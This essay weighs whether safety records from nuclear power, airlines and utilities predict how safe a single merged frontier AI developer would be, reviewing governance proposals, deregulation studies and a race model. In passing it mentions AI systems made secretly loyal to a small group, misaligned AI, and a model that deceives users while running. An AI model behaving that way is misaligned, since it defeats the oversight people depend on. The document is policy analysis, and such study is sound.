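# How far the safety records of aviation, nuclear power and utilities apply to a single frontier AI developer

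## The proposal for a single AI developer and the four differences at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models that write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little help. A few companies build nearly all of them. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead et al., 2026) names four that are racing to build systems smarter than humans: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers are slightly behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of about seven months between the United States and China.

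Some people who fear where the race to build frontier AI will lead would end it by merging the competitors into a single developer, meaning one organisation that alone has the permission or the ability to build frontier AI. Private, national and international versions have all been discussed. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees of three proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a project under the US government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a wider plan, in which the United States leads a partnership of allied governments and private companies that would eventually absorb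 the remaining projects, a shift "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

### Two designs

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asks how merging several Western companies' AGI projects into one would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Forethought is a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do.

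Their answer on racing is mixed. A merger would remove the rivalry between Western companies, but teams inside one project might still race each other, and governments could slow the companies through regulation without merging them. Pooling Western computing power might widen the American lead over China and leave time to pause later. But China might respond by centralising too, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on government protection, but it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks from anyone who wanted to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

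Hadshar and Davidson are more worried about power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several projects, would work more closely with the US government, and would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems. Its founders could build in checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. They consider such checks weaker than competition, because a project can reverse a policy more easily than it can ignore a rival.

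They think it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and their best guess is that it would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends heavily on their beliefs that governments could feasibly regulate the worst racing among Western companies and that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is below 10%. A reader who doubts that regulation would work, or who thinks the danger is much greater, could accept everything they write about power and still favour one project. They also think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

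The philosopher William MacAskill reached a more favourable conclusion about a different project. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network, and drafts a treaty for it in plain English. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for much larger training runs (the long computations that produce a model) than would otherwise happen.

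Each country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. The last 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, though only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

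If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would hold 67%, just over the threshold. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States alone would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. The need for support from six of the nine founders would then be the only outside check on a major decision, and that condition appears in MacAskill's summary but not in the voting rule of his draft treaty. He also proposes physical checks. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the project would split the encrypted weights among the founders.

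The summary gives the project a stricter monopoly than the draft treaty does. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Below that threshold, a member needs no approval.

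The threshold may already be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the treaty's figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the company's strongest models may well have used more. The project could lower its threshold, but every gain in efficiency lets more outsiders train strong models below it, so the officially sole developer could end up with rivals.

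MacAskill tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. His preference does not flatly contradict Hadshar and Davidson, because a coalition of states limits the power of any one country, and that power is a large part of what they fear. But his own main hesitations about the project, compared with well-regulated private companies, include concentrated power, bureaucracy and poor decisions. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and that any sudden acceleration from AI improving its own software will be fairly mild.

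### The case for one developer and the case against

The case for one developer starts from race pressure, the incentive to get a new capability first by cutting precautions. AGI built without regard for safety is quicker and easier to make than safe AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. A developer with no rival has less to lose by waiting. MacAskill thinks that the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI starts to speed up its own development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a project's leaders keep open the option of giving up the goal of building AGI quickly, in case they find compelling evidence that nobody could do it safely. One organisation with a government's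 help should also find it easier than several companies would to protect its weights from theft, though the heavier attacks it attracts could cancel some of that advantage.

However, a single project would give one organisation power over everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use it to seize permanent control, partly because it would be easier to make the AI secretly loyal to particular people. Competing projects employ people with the skill to discover such loyalties and a motive to expose them, but after a merger most of those people would work for the organisation they would have to expose. The same is true of ordinary faults and careless testing, which matter more than coups for the comparison with other industries. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If China did not join, some race pressure would remain, perhaps more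 than before.

There are also alternatives to a merger besides an unrestrained race. In November 2026 Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since published his company's own measurements and offered to work on shared ones (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also explored a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Larsen and colleagues instead want an international deal under which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies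 catch up with the frontier. None of these proposals and early talks yet binds a company to slow down, but they weaken the claim that only a merger could end the race.

### Why people turn to aviation, nuclear power and utilities

Nobody has yet run frontier AI as a monopoly, so there is no direct evidence to settle this argument. Intelsat is a precedent for states that want to own a strategic technology together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it that way, without claiming that a multilateral project is the right approach. Intelsat is less informative about safety, because when a satellite failed in orbit, the main losses were its owners' money and its users' telephone service.

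For evidence on safety, people look to industries that are dangerous, closely regulated and run by one or a few firms. A few large airlines dominate many national markets, one company operates every nuclear power station in France, and most households can buy piped water from only one utility. These industries also have safety records, which count accidents and near misses relative to how much the industry operated, for instance per flight or per year of reactor operation. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did little or no harm. With decades of such records, researchers can ask whether competition or the type of owner was associated with fewer accidents. Using a finding about safety in one industry to predict safety in another, such as how safe a single AI developer would be, is called a transfer.

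The word "monopoly" can mislead here, because a utility's monopoly covers only its own territory. A family in Leeds has to take its water from Yorkshire Water, but the next region has its own water company, with similar pipes and weather and the same national rules, so a regulator can ask why one leaks more than the other. Électricité de France, the French nuclear operator, has no domestic rival, but engineers can compare its dozens of reactors with one another and with reactors abroad.

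A single AI developer in the strict sense would be the only organisation in the world developing frontier AI. The two designs above stop somewhat short of that. A Western project would leave Chinese developers at work, though they might share little about their accidents, and MacAskill's project could hire more than one company. How much either design would reduce the problem depends on what outsiders could learn from the other organisations.

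A single frontier AI developer differs from aviation, nuclear power and utilities in four ways. Three of these, harm to outsiders, irreversible accidents and the lack of a long safety record, apply to frontier AI however many organisations build it. The fourth, the lack of another developer to compare it with, comes from having only one.

- Much of the harm would fall on outsiders. An airline that crashes a plane loses the aircraft, its crew and some of its customers, whereas Finke takes the important risks of AI development to threaten all of humanity, so the developer's internalised share, the fraction of the total harm from an accident that falls on whoever decides how much to spend on safety, could be very small.
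- The accident that matters most may be an irreversible accident, one whose damage nobody can undo and which may rule out a second attempt. Airlines and reactor operators could study their disasters and change their practice afterwards.
- Frontier AI has no long record of failures. The technology is a few years old and changes with each generation of models, so nobody has decades of accidents and near misses from which to estimate the chance of a disaster.
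- There would be no comparator, meaning a similar organisation whose performance shows what another could have achieved. Inspectors could examine the single developer as closely as they liked and still not know whether a competent rival would have done better.

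## What the industry records show about competition, ownership and safety

The closest thing to an experiment on competition and safety took place in American nuclear power. For four decades, every commercial reactor in the United States belonged to a regulated utility, a local monopoly whose prices covered its costs plus a return on its investments. When a reactor stood idle, the utility ran more expensive plants and charged its customers for the difference, so it lost little by running the reactor badly. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. According to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011), utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors between 1999 and 2007 to independent companies, which earned only what the market paid for their power.

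Some policymakers expected the companies that took over reactors from utilities to neglect safety, and others expected them to manage the reactors better. The utilities kept the other 55 reactors, so researchers could compare the two groups.

### Reactors under new owners

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold and unsold reactors using a method called difference-in-differences. She measured how much the sold reactors changed after the sales and subtracted how much the unsold reactors changed over the same period. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the sold reactors went from 1.0 unsafe events a year to 0.5, while the unsold ones went from 0.9 to 0.7. The unsold reactors improved by 0.2 with no change of owner, perhaps because equipment or regulation got better everywhere, so only 0.3 of the 0.5 fall at the sold reactors is attributed to the sales.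 This works if both groups would have improved equally without the sales, which nobody can check directly.

Hausman tracked unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation dose. In a summary for general readers, Hausman explained that all four improved at the sold reactors. Unsafe events are rare, so the individual estimates are noisy, but the results held across several versions of the calculation.

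Her explanation is that accidents shut reactors down, and a shutdown costs far more for an owner that sells power at market prices. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour of operation is profit. Davis and Wolfram put that profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical two-reactor plant. This gives the owner a reason to maintain the equipment well, which also prevents accidents.

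Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the initiating events, correcting several problems they saw in the data and methods of this research, and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect became statistically insignificant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they kept the later years but left out 2008 and 2009. Stopping at 2008 leaves fewer years of data, which could by itself explain the loss of significance. Leaving out two years should matter much less, and a lasting change in management ought to show up in the other years too. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, in the same volume of the journal. The dispute concerns initiating events, so it does not directly affect her results on fires, enforcement and radiation. It is also about whether the sales helped, and Lei and Tsai did not find that they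 made reactors less safe.

The timing of the sales is another reason to doubt that the new owners deserve the credit. In the late 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its oversight, and its inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors. Ten reactors stood idle for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. Plants that have recently performed badly tend to improve under any owner, and repairs made during those long outages could have prevented accidents years later. Davis and Wolfram tested whether this explained the rise in electricity output by leaving out the long outages. The gain shrank somewhat but stayed large. They did not run the same test on safety.

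Davis and Wolfram mainly studied output. Sold reactors produced about 10 percentage points more of the electricity that their original design allowed. The published version of their paper (2012) values the gain at $2.5 billion a year and attributes it mainly to shorter outages. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) replicated the result with more years of data. Output bears on safety because a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to go wrong. If the number of incidents per year had only stayed level, the risk per hour would have fallen.

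The 2011 draft also has some evidence on safety. Automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, fell by about 30% at a reactor after its sale. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% standard for significance. The estimate does rule out a rise of more than about 5%. However, a plain graph of shutdowns per hour of operation shows sold and unsold reactors both improving steadily, with little gap between them. The new owners may also have cut jobs faster. Employment fell by 18% at the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow, against about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept, though they considered the sample too small for a proper statistical test. Critics had feared such cuts, but shutdowns did not rise.

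### Merged ownership

The sales exposed reactors to market prices and put more of them under fewer companies. Before then, most owners had only one or two reactors. By 2009 the three largest companies, Entergy, Exelon and NextEra, operated about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. People who favour merging AI developers could therefore cite the same record as people who favour competition between them.

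Large operators have some practical advantages. A utility with one reactor refuels it about every eighteen months and may need contractors for the work, while a company with a dozen reactors can train its own specialists and send them from plant to plant. FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that had acquired three plants, held a call every morning in which the plants' operators discussed possible problems.

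Davis and Wolfram tried to separate the effect of merged ownership from that of market prices. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with about half a percentage point more output, but in most versions of the calculation this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The association was clearer among reactors that utilities had never sold. They concluded that mergers explained very little of the overall gain in output. They did not separate the two effects in their estimate for emergency shutdowns, so it cannot be used to distinguish a merger's effect on safety from that of market prices.

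France went much further, with one national operator and, as of 2009, essentially the same design for 58 of its 59 reactors. Davis and Wolfram cite Lester and McCabe (1993), who argued that this uniformity helped French operators learn faster from experience. But Lester and McCabe compared how efficiently the reactors ran, not how safely, and the advantage they described came from building one design many times, which a country with several operators could also do.

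### The regulator behind the nuclear results

Hausman's explanation for her result depends on a regulator that can close a plant it considers unsafe, because without that threat an owner might keep running a faulty reactor. She warned that the result might not hold if safety rules became weaker, or at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has little future profit to protect. Owners also have limited liability for a catastrophe, so in her view their private incentive to be safe is never enough on its own.

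Safety seems to depend on the quality of inspectors as well as the rules. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, which they equate to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry. That gain is small, and training scores are only an indirect measure of accident risk. The study is therefore stronger evidence that oversight varies within one national system than that experienced inspectors prevent disasters.

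### Airlines after 1978

Competition changed more in the airline industry. Until 1978 the federal government restricted which routes each airline could fly and suppressed competition on fares. Airlines could then enter markets and set prices much more freely, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety.

In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) reports that the accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after airline deregulation than in the ten years before. The rate had been falling since the 1950s, so this drop alone does not show that competition improved safety. Rose therefore fitted a trend to the years from 1955 to 1977 and found no statistically significant departure from it in later accident rates. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but she thought four years too few to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

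Other researchers tested the critics' prediction that airlines would skimp on maintenance after deregulation. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose summarises, found that the rate per departure of accidents that started with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, faster than the overall accident rate. Kennet followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines and found that after deregulation they went longer between repair shop visits, but their chance of shutting down did not change.

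The new airlines are a possible exception. Barnett and Higgins estimated that passengers on established US airlines faced a fatality risk of 1 in 11.8 million flights between 1979 and 1986. On the new airlines it was 1 in 870,000, more than thirteen times as high. But the new airlines' figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the nineteen companies, and one accident more or fewer would change it by a third.

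After deregulation, commuter airlines with smaller aircraft also replaced jets in many small towns. After adjusting for the number of stops, Rose reports about 0.87 deaths per million passenger trips on the larger commuter airlines, against 0.60 on jets. Driving was more dangerous than either, at roughly 2 deaths per million trips in the same markets. McKenzie and Warner estimated that cheaper flights drew enough people off the roads to prevent 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this estimate implausibly high, but even a fifth of it would exceed the airline passenger deaths in any of the preceding ten years. Part of the safety benefit of competition therefore came from lower fares and did not depend on airlines flying more carefully.

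### Profits and accidents

Competition could still harm safety by squeezing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, so she used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of rare events. In simplified form it is:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × profit margin in the previous year + other factors)

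The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the year. Rose used the previous year's profit because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She estimated b at −0.97, so an airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference between airlines, would have about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

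The estimate has a standard error of 0.54, so it falls a little short of statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This second result is more persuasive because it largely rules out the explanation that good managers make some airlines both more profitable and more careful.

The link between profits and safety was strongest at the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, and large airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data were too thin to establish that the two groups differed, so Rose also examined 26 airlines' reports of near misses, or "incidents". Each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reported incidents at the largest. Incident reports are less reliable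 than accident counts, because a careful airline may report more of its problems. Rose suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money or closer attention from the FAA, which would make them less likely to cut safety spending when profits fall. She did not take her result as an argument for or against deregulation, because that would also require knowing how deregulation affected profits.

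Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a different pattern. According to Brigham Young University, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10% that profits moved away from the target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%, and airlines were safest when they did much better or much worse than in recent years. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that poorer airlines are less safe. Managers may cut precautions when a small saving would let them reach the target, which is close to what people mean by race pressure, but the statistics cannot show what those managers were thinking.

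More recent evidence from outside aviation and nuclear power suggests that competition harms safety. *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (2025) isolated the effect of competition by using cuts in import tariffs, which suddenly expose domestic firms to foreign rivals. Firms under heavier competition broke workplace safety standards more often and paid larger penalties. Pressure from stock analysts increased the effect, and unions reduced it. These violations mostly endanger a firm's own workers, and the number recorded depends on how often inspectors visit, so the study provides little evidence about disasters that harm the public.

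Theory is also inconclusive. *Does Employer Monopsony Power Increase Occupational Accidents?*, a study of Kentucky coal mines, presents a model in which workers have few other jobs to go to. In the model, each additional employer except the second lowers the average accident rate, but according to the paper, other assumptions could give different results.

### Four disasters

Public arguments about monopoly and safety usually start from disasters rather than statistics. Four come up often:

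- **Chernobyl:** In April 1986 a reactor at a Soviet state power station in Ukraine exploded during a safety test, and critics of state monopolies cite it because the authorities had not told the operators about known flaws in the design.
- **Fukushima Daiichi:** In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at a Japanese plant and three reactors melted down, and critics of monopoly cite it because the owner, a regional monopoly, had failed to act on its own estimates of how high a tsunami could be.
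- **Pacific Gas and Electric:** This Californian monopoly utility pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its power line started the 2018 Camp Fire, and critics of monopoly cite it as a case of neglected maintenance.
- **Boeing 737 MAX:** Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down, and critics of competition cite the crashes because Boeing had been hurrying to match a new Airbus model.

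A state monopoly, two private regional monopolies and one member of a global duopoly each had a catastrophe. These cases show how particular organisations failed, but not which market structure fails more often, because the list leaves out the monopolies and competitors that operated without a disaster.

### What the studies have in common

The statistical studies avoid that problem by counting events that happen often. American reactors had 831 emergency shutdowns between 1999 and 2009, about 0.73 per reactor per year. The airlines Rose studied averaged 1.3 accidents a year each, but only one fatal accident every six years. To draw conclusions about catastrophes, researchers must assume that the conditions behind small events also produce large ones. Hausman makes this assumption for reactors. Rose makes a similar one for airlines and could test it roughly, because there were enough fatal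 accidents to show that higher profits went with fewer of them too. American reactors have had too few meltdowns for such a test.

In all of the nuclear and airline studies, an established regulator also stayed in charge of safety while prices or owners changed. The studies depend on long records from many similar operators. For comparison, Hausman needed the reactors that utilities kept, and Rose needed three decades of accidents at 35 airlines. None of the studies covers an industry in which one firm replaced all the others. Even after the reactor sales, the three largest American operators together had only a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

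In her doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, Hausman called the effect of deregulation on harm to third parties "highly context-dependent", though she thought some of the mechanisms would apply beyond nuclear power. She lists a study in progress, with Sarah Armitage and Judson Boomhower, on whether the owners of oil and gas wells cut costs or cut corners.

When American reactor and airline operators had to compete on price under a regulator that could still stop them operating, the failures that researchers could count did not become more frequent. After Lei and Tsai's corrections, the evidence that reactors became safer is weak. Among smaller airlines, financial pressure was associated with more accidents, so a regulator does not remove the danger entirely. The nuclear record shows a small, uncertain gain in output from merging operators, but it includes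 no separate estimate of the effect on safety.

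## When a finding from one industry can be carried to another

Applying the airline and reactor results to AI developers requires a reason to expect them to hold there too. Statisticians call this the problem of external validity, and most writing about it warns about what might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead asked which assumptions, if true, would let a researcher apply a causal effect measured in one population to another where nobody can run the experiment.

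### The transport formula

Their opening example is a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles estimate how a treatment affects people in each age group. They want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If a person of a given age responds to the treatment in the same way in both cities, then:

P_NY(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(y | do(x), z) × P_NY(z)

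Here y is the outcome, such as falling ill, and z is an age group. The expression do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment rather than observing who chose to take it. The first factor on the right is the chance of the outcome among treated people of age z in Los Angeles, which the trial provides. The second is the share of New Yorkers who are of age z, which a census provides. Σ_z adds up the product of the two over every age group. The effect in the target is therefore the average of the effects within each type of case, weighted by how common that type is in the target.

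Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a treatment prevents 10 illnesses per thousand young people and 30 per thousand old people. If Los Angeles is 70% young, the average there is 16 per thousand. If New York is 50% young, its average is 20 per thousand, which can be calculated without running a second trial.

The formula requires an effect for every type of case that occurs in the target. If the trial enrolled nobody over 80, the census would still give the share of New Yorkers over 80, but there would be no effect to multiply it by. A larger trial of younger people would not help, because the researchers assumed only that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, not that people of different ages do.

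The same gap can appear in a prediction about accidents. Imagine that some change in an industry's structure cut accidents by 20% wherever researchers studied it, and that an official wants to know what it would do in a new industry. Half of the new industry's accidents happen in situations like those in the studies. The other half happen in situations that nobody has studied, where the change might do anything from halving accidents to doubling them. The two extremes are:

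- **Best case:** ½ × (−20%) + ½ × (−50%) = −35%
- **Worst case:** ½ × (−20%) + ½ × (+100%) = +40%

The average effect therefore lies between a 35% fall and a 40% rise. Even though half of the cases fit the research perfectly, the official cannot tell whether the change would make the industry safer. With these numbers, a fall is certain only if fewer than one accident in six comes from the unfamiliar situations. If all accidents do, the 20% no longer applies and the effect could be anything from a 50% fall to a doubling. More studies of the familiar situations would not narrow this range.

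For a single AI developer, the weights needed to adjust the finding are also missing. A census provides them for New York, but no single developer exists, so nobody can observe what share of its accidents would occur in familiar situations. Some would involve familiar problems, such as staff who skip a checklist or a thief who gets into a secure site, which airlines and utilities have dealt with for decades. Misaligned AI has no close counterpart in a jet engine or a water main.

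Sorting cases into types can also mislead when the type is only correlated with whatever changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim alter their example so that the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill does not change how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills younger, they will tend to be younger than Los Angeles residents with the same score, and the treatment's effect at each skill level will differ between the cities. Data on treatment, skill and illness alone cannot show whether this is happening. Sorting industries by whether they are monopolies carries the same risk, because a water company may be kept safe by its regulator or by comparison with neighbouring companies, and not by being a monopoly.

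### Carrying over a mechanism

Even when accident figures from one industry don't apply to another, the explanation for them sometimes does. A researcher who knows why a change reduced accidents in one industry can ask whether the same cause would operate in another. Pearl and Bareinboim represent this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and marks show where the two populations might differ. A researcher who leaves a variable unmarked is claiming that whatever determines it works the same way in both populations, and has to defend that claim from knowledge of the subject. If every variable has to be marked, there are no grounds for applying the finding to the second industry.

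Hausman's explanation of the reactor results is that a costly shutdown gives the owner a reason to maintain its equipment. For this to work on an AI developer, the faults that interrupt its service would have to be the faults that lead to disasters. A worn pump can both interrupt a reactor's service and lead to a disaster, but a model that deceives its users may keep running without interruption. Someone would also need the power to order a stop, and in AI that power is still limited and uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI's risks remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A government could create the power to order a stop by law, but it could not so easily make dangerous models break down.

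Even when a mechanism carries over, it usually indicates only the direction of an effect. For example, it can support the claim that costly stoppages would make a developer more careful, but not an estimate of how much. Some other feature of AI development could also have a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Pearl and Bareinboim also argue that researchers tend to publish the threats to a comparison but not the assumptions that would justify it, because listing threats makes them look prudent, whereas stating the assumptions invites attack on each one.

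### Forty-three uses of the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Much of this literature concerns weapons. The work closest to industrial safety is fairly new and examines how governments regulate nuclear power, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz describes this work as quite optimistic that AI regulators could build on proven methods.

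Scholars agree on many of the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder for inspectors to detect and monitor than uranium. It changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also has uses across the whole economy, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did with nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

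Hatz mainly concludes that many uses of the analogy still work despite these differences, because they don't depend on close similarity. One is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to ask whether rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI systems. Another is to learn what to avoid. Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Precedents can also make bold proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, American officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, which makes a similar plan for AI seem less outlandish.

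These benefits are real, but people who cite utilities or airlines in the argument over a single developer want to know whether accidents would become more or less common, and they can't learn that from a concept or a cautionary tale. Hatz's selection of works may also make the analogy look more productive than it is, because she left out articles that made no recommendation for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. An article that concluded nuclear history had nothing to offer might well have been excluded on both grounds. Some of the scholars she reviewed raise the more basic problem that the nuclear age happened once, so nobody can check how it would have gone under other arrangements.

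### Price competition and race pressure

Whether a finding carries over also depends on how companies in each industry compete. Airlines sell a well-understood service and compete on price and convenience rather than to be first, and a regulated utility may not compete at all. This limits the comparison that Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, made in September 2026, when he suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said success would mean running on time and not having had a crash for longer than anyone can remember.

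AI developers compete on price too, but they also race to reach new capabilities first. A developer that wins may be able to use its systems to speed up its own research and extend its lead, so by delaying a few months it could lose far more than a few months' sales. Under the transport formula, competition on price and competition to be first are different types of case. The airline and reactor studies measured the effect of price competition, so they provide no estimate of the effect of a race.

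*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a theoretical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

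A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

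- **The gain:** its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, because with probability s the AI works and the team gets 1 where it would have got 1 − e. The expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- **The loss:** if the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop adjusting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If that comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

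| Teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. A larger μ reduces it, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting precautions. The percentages are not empirical estimates.

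Information about capabilities raises the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it needs only enough of a lead to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity, because the runner-up gets s × (1 − e) by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a longer lead allows more safety.

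Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, but in their model extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 5, their formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

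### A team with no rival

Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse a lone team, and their formulas do not cover one, because they assume that a team can win more often by cutting its precautions. But a lone team's choice follows from the payoffs. It wins whatever it does, because it has no rival. It gets 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is s, and it chooses complete safety to maximise s.

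This result gives little support to the case for a single developer, because it is almost true by definition. Rivalry is the model's only source of carelessness. The team has no budget or deadline, its managers never misjudge how safe their system is, and it loses as much from a disaster as it would have gained from success. Chernobyl exploded even though the Soviet state had no competitor in the electricity business.

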